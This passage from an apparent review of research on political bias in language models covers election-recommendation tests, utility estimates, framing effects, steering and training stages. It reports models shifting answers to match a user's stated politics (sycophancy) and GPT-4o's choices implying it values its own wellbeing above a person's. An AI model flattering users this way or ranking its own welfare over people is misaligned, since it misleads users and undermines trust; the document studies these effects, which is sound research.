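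The two models in Convovo's test also used different sources. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI. This fits the difference in their choices but doesn't show what caused it. Conservative sources may have led Grok to favour Republicans, or Grok may have searched for such sources because it already favoured Republicans. Wikipedia is an even weaker explanation for GPT's choices. An encyclopedia article on a race normally lists the candidates' positions without recommending anyone, so GPT still had to judge which positions were better.

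Convovo used the API rather than the consumer apps, and OpenAI told TechCrunch that such tests do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Convovo did find that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, so ordinary users of either app would probably not have received these recommendations. But businesses build their own products on the API, and a voter using one of those could get such recommendations unless the business had added instructions against them.

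### Why turning search off did not settle it

Convovo also tested the models without search. Because the models might then lack information about who was running, one version of the question listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok's sources would have looked decisive if it had switched from Republicans to Democrats, and less important if it had kept choosing Republicans.

Instead, Grok mostly stopped answering. It refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Grok gave something other than a refusal at least once in only 38 races, and those races may be unusual.

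The refusals don't show that search caused Grok's Republican choices, because the question had changed as well. Asking a model to "choose between this Democrat and this Republican" is more openly partisan than giving it the name of a race, and may be more likely to trigger a rule against taking sides. To separate the two changes, a tester would have to list the candidates' names and leave search on.

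Removing search can also affect refusals directly, as it apparently did with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Japanese study. A model may have learned to make a recommendation only when it can cite sources. Turning search off then changes both the facts available and whether the model will make a recommendation, so the tester can't isolate the effect of the facts.

Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or roughly 900 words, that the researchers could neither read nor remove. This hidden text may have been routine directions for using the search tool, but it may also have included instructions about political questions, like some that xAI has published for Grok. If the text was different when search was off, that alone could have caused the refusals.

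### Choosing what to look for

Even with a perfect record of what each model read, it would be hard to separate the effects of facts from those of values. A user who asks "Whom should I vote for?" hasn't specified what makes a candidate good. The model has to choose what to look up, such as taxes, abortion, experience or scandals, and that choice may already reflect how much weight it gives to different values.

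The earlier example of two models judging a minimum wage rise shows how this could happen. Model B gives more weight to jobs, so it might search for "minimum wage job losses", while model A searches for "minimum wage family incomes". Studies that find large job losses are more likely to appear in B's results. The models would then make different forecasts, and their disagreement would look factual even though it began with the greater weight B gives to jobs.

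The Japanese prompts partly avoided this problem by stating which issue mattered to the voter. Convovo's prompts left that decision to the models, so its results reflect a mix of facts, values and answering rules, and the listed sources aren't enough to separate them.

A tester could learn more by swapping the models' sources. The tester would save the pages each model found, turn search off, and ask GPT to choose using Grok's pages and Grok to choose using GPT's. If GPT still chose Democrats after reading Grok's conservative sources, the pages it had found itself would be an unlikely cause of its choices. If it switched to Republicans, the pages would strongly affect its choices, and the tester would then need to find out why Grok had found them and GPT had not.

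A tester could run Grok's queries through GPT's search tool to help find out why the sources differ. If the same conservative sites came back, the wording of the queries would be responsible, and if they didn't, the difference would lie in ranking or access. The tester could then tell both models which issues the voter cares about and see whether their queries became more alike. If they did, the models had probably been filling in different priorities of their own. Neither test would work with a model that refuses whenever it can't search for itself, as Grok 4.7 mostly did.

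## Different weights on competing values

Researchers usually estimate a model's value weights from its choices, because the weights aren't listed anywhere. They have the model choose between outcomes many times, then calculate which weights best explain its choices.

### From choices to weights

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models this way. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt showed a model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated a prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, the software concentrated on pairs that the model seemed to value about equally or that had seldom been sampled.

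The method gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because a model doesn't always choose the same way, the utility is a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², not a fixed number. The predicted chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ uses the normal curve to turn a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. The software adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, much as a developer fits a reward model to raters' choices.

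To get from utilities to exchange rates, the researchers varied the amount of each good, N, and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

On this curve, every doubling of the amount adds the same utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's curves for families leaving poverty and for jobs saved both have a = 0.4, but b is 0.7 higher for families. If each variance is 0.5, the model will pick 100 families over 100 jobs about 76% of the time, since Φ(0.7) is 0.76. The exchange rate is the ratio of jobs to families at which the two utilities are equal. Solving 0.4 × ln(ratio) = 0.7 gives a ratio of e^1.75, or about 5.8, so one family counts as much as nearly six jobs.

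If a were only 0.2, the same calculation would give 33 jobs per family, although the model would still pick the families only 76% of the time when the numbers were equal. A mild preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate when quantities have little effect on the model's choices.

In the study's most striking results, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The curves fitted its choices closely, so the pattern wasn't random. But the prompt described the options as observations about the world and asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred. News that doctors had saved a thousand people in a poor country might imply better hospitals there, which would help many others too. Some of the differences between countries could come from inferences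 like this rather than from the value the model puts on a life.

### What the utility of a policy contains

Mixing facts and values is a much more serious problem for policies. Mazeika and colleagues used the same forced choices for 150 policy proposals for the United States, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They also had a Llama model simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, then compared all the resulting utilities using a method that finds the directions in which they differ most. The main direction separated left from right, and the language models sat close together. The researchers conclude that the models have highly clustered political values.

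It would be safer to say that the models' verdicts cluster than that their values do, because a verdict on a proposal also depends on the consequences the model assumes. A model that predicts that the death penalty deters murder may rank abolition lower for that reason, whatever its values. In the earlier minimum-wage example, the gap between models A and B would count as a difference in values under this method, although most of it came from their forecasts.

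The study's findings support this reading. The larger models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of their utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by each one's chances. In 20 small scenarios where one situation could lead to another, the larger models' utility for the starting situation also tended to depend on where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely. If a model's utility for a means depends on the results it predicts, its utility for a policy must depend partly on its forecasts of the policy's effects.

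A model has less to forecast when it chooses between outcomes than when it judges policies. "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" leaves open how and where, but it leaves far fewer questions than a proposal for a carbon tax does. Despite their other problems, the exchange rates are therefore better evidence of value weights than the 150 proposals are.

### Does a forced choice show a preference?

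A model that must answer "A" or "B" will produce a choice even when it has no preference. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B" when their preferences were weak, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when no other answer is allowed. If a model picks "A" in both orders, each outcome wins half the time, and the method records a tie. Treating these answers as ties made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting choices not used to fit them, which is good evidence for the argument.

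They also tested whether wording matters by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside programming tasks. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. However, none of these changes replaced one side's political vocabulary with the other's.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, changing only contested terms, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1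 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a much stronger objection to estimates for some models than for others.

Loaded terms can also imply factual claims about the people they describe. Another part of the study used questions with openly different assumptions, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. Answers to the two sides' versions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for the terminology questions. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so assumptions alone may not explain the larger gap, but a model's answer can evidently change considerably without any change in how it weighs values.

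*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of forcing a choice by adding two options, "equal preference" and "depends". The study first asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which those values conflicted. When the added options were available in the abstract comparisons, models chose them between 48% and 100% of the time.

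When Llama 3.1 405B had to answer every question, its ranking of values in the abstract had a correlation of about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank values in the abstract, which suggests that forcing an answer had filled the first ranking with weak preferences. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. That fall is harder to interpret because the researchers dropped all neutral answers before making the rankings, which left few choices to base them on.

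"Depends" also means something different from "equal". A model asked whether privacy matters more than protection isn't told how great the danger is or how much privacy is at stake, so "depends" may be the most accurate answer. If a tester insists on a choice, the model has to assume those details, and two models that give the two values the same weights could assume different ones.

### Questionnaires, dilemmas and reported reasons

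Asking a model what it values is much easier than testing how it responds when values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models first completed a standard 40-item questionnaire on ten values, which include security, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and nature). They then answered 1,440 questions in which two values conflicted. In one, an upstream country plans a huge water project that will give it regional dominance but devastate the ecosystem downstream. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, from 1 to 6. Its scores correlated with those of human raters about as well as the humans' scores correlated with one another.

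All ten models scored higher on tradition and benevolence (care for people one is close to) in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64 points respectively. Nine models scored lower on conformity, by 0.99 on average, and eight scored lower on universalism, by 0.53. The researchers measured each value against the model's own average, so when one score rose, others had to fall.

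A model can endorse every value on a questionnaire, so the results unsurprisingly change when it has to choose between them. But its choice can also depend on factual judgements. In another scenario, a government wants to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. A model that predicts the monitoring will fail can choose freedom without giving security a low weight. The study therefore shows that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to a model's choices, but not how much of the difference between the two comes from weights.

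In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared a model's choices with the reason it gave for each one. In the policy part of the test, a model chose between two policies rated low, medium or high on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Neither policy was better on all four attributes. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most to its choice.

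The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate the weight it gave each attribute. For example, if effectiveness has a weight of 1 and ease of implementation a weight of 0.5, a policy that is one level more effective but one level harder to implement scores 0.5 higher overall, which their formula converts to about a 62% chance of being chosen. They then used the weights to predict choices on 100 new problems.

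Across eight versions of four small models, the weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices about policies, drugs and software. The attribute that was decisive according to the weights matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. For policies alone, the figures were higher, at 83.2% and 69.7%. Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes had contributed about equally. The mismatch rate was 42% in those cases and 11% when one attribute had clearly contributed more.

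The researchers also checked which was more accurate when the weights and the model's stated reason disagreed. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute that the weights had identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. A model's stated reason is therefore useful evidence, but the pattern of its choices is a better guide when the two conflict.

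Even these weights can reflect beliefs about cause and effect as well as values. The model's instructions were to choose whichever policy would most improve the community's situation over five years, so it might weight compliance heavily only because it expects policies to fail when people ignore them. Isolating values would require attributes that people want for their own sake, such as higher incomes or more freedom.

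In a modest sense, a model has a weight if its choices follow a stable pattern, which predicts new choices and changes in the expected way when someone alters the options. A model can have such a weight without being able to report it, as people often do. The weight applies only to the kind of choice tested. If jobs have a weight of 0.6 in forced choices and 0.4 in policy essays, neither figure is the true one, and a tester should report both.

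### Similar values, opposite verdicts

Political conversations are usually longer and messier than a choice between two options, so *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) gave eight models twenty role-play scenarios, each with four stages. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. The model first describes its reaction, then weighs safety against privacy. Next, crime falls, but the system warns the model's character about a minor offence, and the model has to name what it won't give up. Finally, the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect, and the model says what it has sacrificed. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 20 on each of ten traits, such as egalitarianism and individual responsibility.

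Seven of the eight models had similar profiles. Grok 4.1, the exception, scored 7.5 for egalitarianism, compared with 14.2 to 16.0 for the others, and 17.4 for individual responsibility, compared with 12.6 to 14.6. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the paper gives Grok three overall scores, −22.7, −17.8 and −7.8, and describes the last as not significantly different from zero. Grok is clearly to the right of the other models, but these scores differ too much to establish how far it is from the centre.

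The models took more definite positions under pressure, but their overall scores changed little. Average commitment rose from 3.1 out of 5 when they were asked directly to 4.5 during the scenarios, and no model's overall score shifted by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini are the most useful pair for separating facts from values. Their scores were within 1.7 points of each other on every trait, yet GPT supported a $25 minimum wage and Claude opposed it, and they also disagreed about a halfway house in the neighbourhood. If their values are as close as their scores, different forecasts of the wage's effects would be a natural explanation, since economists have far less experience of a $25 minimum than of smaller rises. But the scores are averages over twenty scenarios, so the models may still have weighed jobs and wages differently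 in this one. Khetan and Khetan didn't ask the models for forecasts, which might have shown which explanation is right.

A model may also reject a fact stated in the scenario. When the camera scenario gave the fall in crime as 40%, Grok's response dismissed the figure as "specious". Its defence of privacy may therefore reflect doubt that the cameras would reduce crime by much, rather than a willingness to accept more crime. The values might also be the character's and not the model's, as the researchers acknowledge.

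### When the answer follows the user

The weight a model gives to competing values seems to depend partly on who is asking. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave eight of their models invented biographies of the user before asking questions from national election surveys. Liberal users got more liberal answers and conservative users more conservative ones. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

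The way this weight moves is a fixed property of the model, although the weight itself moves too much to be one. A shop assistant who recommends whatever each customer seems to like sells in a consistent way, though the recommendations reveal little about the assistant's own taste. Qwen's answers moved more than twice as far as Claude's, a real difference between the models that may matter more to users than the difference between their answers to someone who has revealed nothing.

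The biographies may have changed which facts the models reported, as the simulated users' politics did in *AI Pandering*, rather than how the models weighed competing values. A model may also interpret a survey question from a self-described conservative as a request for the answer that would suit a conservative, in which case it would be following an answering rule. A shift in weights would be much more likely if the user's ideology still changed the answer when the question stated every consequence and asked for the model's own verdict.

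Direct instructions have an even larger effect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models argued for one side of a value conflict, the other or neither, depending on the role in the prompt. Scores for the values moved in the expected order in 93 of 100 model-value combinations, and opposing roles differed by an average of 2.46 points on the six-point scale. A model that argues as a security official when told to is following instructions, so its score is weak evidence of how the model itself weighs those values.

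When prompts invited criticism of a value, all ten models turned against tradition, power and four other values, but none turned against universalism or self-direction (independence of thought and action). A value that a model does not turn against even when invited to criticise it is a better candidate for the model's own than one inferred from the score on a single prompt. Even so, the models may have avoided criticising these two values because of their training, without giving them any more weight when making a choice.

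### Changing the answer from inside

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In the usual method, researchers record these numbers while the model processes liberal and conservative material, then subtract one average from the other. The result, called a direction, is a list of numbers they can add to or subtract from the model's activity while it writes. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an early political example, contrasted simulations of a neutral person and a typical Democrat to make a model's answers more neutral.

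Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, used 874 political prompts to find such directions in two small models and tested them on another 126 prompts. Pushing Gemma 2 9B in the conservative direction steadily produced more conservative answers, but the same treatment mostly made Llama 3.1 8B refuse. Gemma began refusing too when Kabir switched off 71 of its internal features connected with politics. A model may therefore refuse a political question because it can't represent the view it has to express, and not only because a rule forbids an answer. But Kabir accepts that switching off the features may also have damaged other abilities.

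Other researchers have shifted answers in more models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that altering 256 of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, shifted its political-compass position under all 11 wordings tested. In other languages, the altered model more often failed to give a valid answer. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used four political dimensions instead of a single left–right line, and steered the text of eight models. Steering along a single line could change several concepts at once, because they found that inside Llama 3 8B the right-leaning concept of the free market overlapped with the left-leaning concept of civil liberty.

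These experiments show that something inside the model affects its political answers, but not that it is a value weight. A direction taken from political text probably carries forecasts as well as priorities, as an instruction to answer as a libertarian can, and it may also carry definitions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that just telling Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican changed how it represented the relations between common English words.

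Asking the altered model factual questions would help show whether its factual beliefs had changed too. Kabir measured Gemma's political answers and refusals, but not whether it still made the same predictions about policies. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models to judge an argument by its logical form, instead of by whether its content was believable, sharply lowered their scores on tests of factual knowledge. That steering was meant to suppress content, so steering along a political direction might do less damage, but it could still change factual beliefs.

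Retraining a model to match people's votes has the same problem as using raters' scores, because neither votes nor scores include the reasons behind them. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which six citizens voted on each question. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not trained on, and its political lean visibly shrank. The training also kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before, which probably protected its general knowledge.

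A better experiment would ask for forecasts and verdicts both before and after steering. Suppose that Gemma predicts the same job losses from a $25 minimum wage after steering, but now opposes it. A changed jobs forecast couldn't explain the new verdict, so the tester could check whether Gemma now accepts fewer lost jobs for a given rise in incomes. If its predicted losses had doubled instead, steering would have changed a factual premise, even if it was described as changing the model's values.

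## What pretraining and post-training contribute

Training produces the model that steering later alters. Each stage of training can change the model's factual premises, value weights and answering rules, some more easily than others. Pretraining supplies nearly all the claims and arguments the model knows. Training on example answers comes next, and its clearest effect is on whether the model takes a side. Training on ratings can strengthen anything that raters consistently prefer.

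Many studies can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training because they test only finished models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Rozado (2024) as examples of this common approach, which uses survey-style or multiple-choice questions. Newer studies search the training text or test copies of one model saved after each stage.

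### What gets into the training text

Most developers start with a crawl of the open web. An active minority of users writes most of the text there, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and people in rich Western democracies write more than their share. Developers then discard most of this text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one standard set of filters, which removes duplicates and low-quality pages, keeps about 2.1% of it.

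Developers often define quality by example. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes a filter that Google used for an earlier model, PaLM. The filter is a small classifier trained with Wikipedia, books and a selection of web pages as good examples and ordinary crawled pages as bad ones, so it favours pages that resemble the good examples. On rent caps, a filter like this would probably keep an encyclopaedia's summary of the economic research and drop a tenant's angry post about a landlord. The model would then see one kind of argument more often than the other, even though nobody had taken a side.

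Other choices are openly political. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the developers of a model for European languages apply extra filters to Russian text. Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on those subjects mostly repeat the official view. In languages with little other text online, state media can make up much of what is available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media's share of web data reaches 17.8% in Uyghur.

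Such choices can change a model's answers. In an early demonstration, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave two small models extra pretraining on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. The models' Political Compass scores generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. The largest shift they highlight, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, followed training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most of the others were small.

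Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, used text found in real training data. They matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public collection to media that the Chinese state scripts or curates, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. They then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

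The extra text must have caused the change, because it was the only difference between the two versions of the model. But the model was trained on these articles last, and they might have less effect when scattered through trillions of words. The measure also mixes facts with values. A more favourable answer might make more positive claims about the government's achievements or give more weight to public order.

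Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine people compared answers in Chinese and English to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. State media in the training text would explain this, though nobody outside the companies can check.

### The politics of open training data

A few developers publish their training text, which lets researchers measure its political leaning directly. For *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled six datasets used to train three open models and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

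| Training stage | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Pretraining, final part | OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Pretraining | Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pretraining | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Rated pairs of answers | OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

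The true imbalance may be larger, because in a check on news articles the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model trained on this text may therefore learn the left's arguments on housing better than the right's, and the reverse on tax.

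Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the text with the models' own stances on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already above 0.9 after pretraining and reached 0.96 after training on example answers.

These correlations are limited evidence that pretraining data shapes a model's stances. Each was calculated from only eight data points, and the one for Pythia (0.66) was not statistically significant. The four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. If commercial developers' web text is equally similar, pretraining can explain why models share a political lean much better than it can explain why they differ. The datasets did differ in the strength of their lean on some subjects,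 including free-market economics.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) looked at narrower questions, the issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases. The models' answers followed the stances in their pretraining text, or in the closest public approximation to it, but did not closely follow public opinion. The study found no significant link between the answers and post-training data. Post-training could still have affected the answers, because even if its data contains few documents about any particular court case, as is probable, a model can learn from answers on one topic, such as rent, how to answer questions on another, such as abortion.

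### What example answers teach

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The study compared two popular sets of example answers, neither of which was meant to teach political views. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks with answers. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Training on each set quickly shifted the models' answers in the same direction. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training.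 Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

Training on WildChat seems to teach the model an answering rule. GPT-3.5 tended to stay neutral or refuse in these conversations, so a developer who trains on them can copy OpenAI's rule without writing one down. Alpaca's effect is harder to interpret. Its examples are supportive on most topics, so the model may have learned to speak well of whatever the question mentions, including immigration. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average stance, which doesn't separate forecasts, weights and rules.

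*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) offers stronger evidence that post-training can change the answering rule and leave much else in place. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The pretrained version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". It switched sides from sentence to sentence, as we would expect from a program that imitates text. The post-trained version responded to every political sentence by describing the issue or listing several perspectives.

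Tam also examined the model's internal activity. Earlier work had used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in this activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Post-training shrank the range of scores along this direction by more than three quarters. When Tam pushed both versions towards features linked with partisan rhetoric, the pretrained version began calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained version stayed balanced. In the earlier work, however, a push along the whole direction had made even the post-trained version switch political sides, so it could still write partisan text but no longer did so by default.

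The comparison covers one small model from 2024. Its post-training combined example answers with rated pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two taught the model neutrality. The result does help explain why a model can seem balanced in essays but left-leaning in quizzes, which don't accept the balanced answer it has learned to give. The side it picks in a quiz could come from either pretraining or post-training.

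Post-training also sometimes reverses a stance. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found mostly small or moderate differences between pretrained models and their post-trained versions, but two sizes of Llama 3.1 changed sides on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-leaning result is almost unavoidable because the usual aims of post-training, making a model helpful, honest and harmless, correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. That correlation might explain why left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by six to one in OLMo 3's example answers. But Grok's more conservative answers suggest that developers have more choice than the title implies.

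### How ratings amplify small differences

Suppose a developer asks raters to choose between answer X, which supports a rent cap, and answer Y, which opposes it, and 55% prefer X. To predict that split, the reward model must score X higher than Y by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the model that entered this stage. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between the two is

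new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. With β = 0.1, X's lead of 0.20 becomes a factor of e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that was equally likely to give either answer at the start will now give X 7.4 times as often as Y, which is about 88% of the time. If a second developer's raters split 45 to 55, its model will give X only about 12% of the time.

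Fairly similar groups of raters could produce these two splits. Suppose 70% of left-leaning raters and 30% of right-leaning raters prefer X. A pool with five left-leaning raters for every three right-leaning ones will prefer X by 55 to 45, and a pool with the opposite mix will prefer Y by the same margin. Replacing a quarter of the raters would turn one pool into the other.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that they start with equal odds, that the reward model matches the raters exactly and that training reaches the best trade-off. Changing these assumptions changes the result a great deal. With β = 1, the model gives X 55% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If β stays at 0.1 but the model initially gave X only 10% of the time, the first developer's training raises that to 45%.

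In real ratings, the preferred and rejected answers seldom differ so clearly in stance. In the two public sets of rated answers that Bhatia and colleagues used, they mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Training on these sets usually changed the models' stances less than training on example answers had. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which seems slightly too strong, because on climate change two of the three training methods raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points, mainly by reducing the share of neutral ones.

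They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and rewarded the supportive one. The effect on answers about immigration depended on the training method. DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support by 53 points in the smallest Llama model. SimPO, a variant that drops the comparison with the starting model, raised it by 15. PPO, which uses a reward model and the penalty from the rent-cap example, had no effect. When the researchers rewarded opposition instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way, which is roughly what we would expect from the rent-cap example when the rewarded answer starts out rare.

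The formula gives the end point of ideal training, and a real training run may stop far from it, so 88% is not a reliable forecast. A weaker penalty let PPO change the model more, as the formula predicts. But with DPO, which in theory has the same best trade-off, a weaker penalty produced a smaller change.

Identical ratings can also produce different reward models, because a reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love". Another, from the same developer and trained on the same ratings but built on Meta's Llama, scored "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models. Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant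 both through the model it is built on and through the reward model that scores its answers.

More ratings reduced the gap, but in the study's own training runs it took roughly 100,000 rated pairs to remove most of the difference between Gemma and Llama. The same number did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. This evidence comes closer than most to isolating values, since a one-word answer contains no forecast. However, a preference for the word "freedom" doesn't show how much freedom a model would give up for lower rents.

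A training stage's effect also depends on the data the developer uses in it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo models. In a chat model, the preference appeared only when training on rated pairs began. It hardly appeared in a reasoning model that went through the same stages, because that model's pairs compared good and bad reasoning instead of good and bad behaviour.

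### Learning to agree with the user

Researchers often blame ratings for models' habit of telling users what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Preferences* by following three open models through training. In one test, an invented user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The figures show how often the model chose the user's side, averaged over questions about politics, philosophy and language research.

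| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After rated pairs | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models mostly acquire the habit of agreeing with users before they train on ratings. This is clear for SmolLM3 but less clear for the other two models, because a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time if the invented users were evenly split. Measured from that 50% baseline, OLMo 3 had acquired only about two-thirds of its final tendency by the end of training on example answers. Its largest increase came after training on rated pairs, in a stage that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

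The high figures after pretraining are also disputed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) used different tests and found that four of five pretrained models almost never changed their answers to follow a cue in the prompt, while their post-trained versions did so much more often. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may answer as the user would after a long biography but not after a brief hint.

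### Neutral text that shifts political scores

OLMo 3's late increase suggests that training with no political content can still change political answers. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They gave four small chat models further training on four political datasets, including news articles and political conversations, and four neutral ones, including film reviews and mathematics. They then ran the Political Compass Test nearly 2,700 times with varied prompts and settings.

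Training on political text was no more likely to shift the scores than training on neutral text. Across the four models and the test's two scales, neutral datasets produced a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons and political ones in 24. 48% of Llama 3's answers changed after training on mathematics, and 46% changed after training on questions and answers from Canadian politics.

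The training data may be part of the explanation. Kamal and colleagues chose datasets about politics, whereas Feng and colleagues chose datasets that took a political side, and text from several sides would not obviously push a model in one direction. Counting significant shifts also doesn't measure their size. The content of the data did seem to affect the direction of Llama's changes. Of its changed answers, 72% moved to the right after training on general conversations, and 74% moved to the left after training on political ones. The other models did not follow this pattern.

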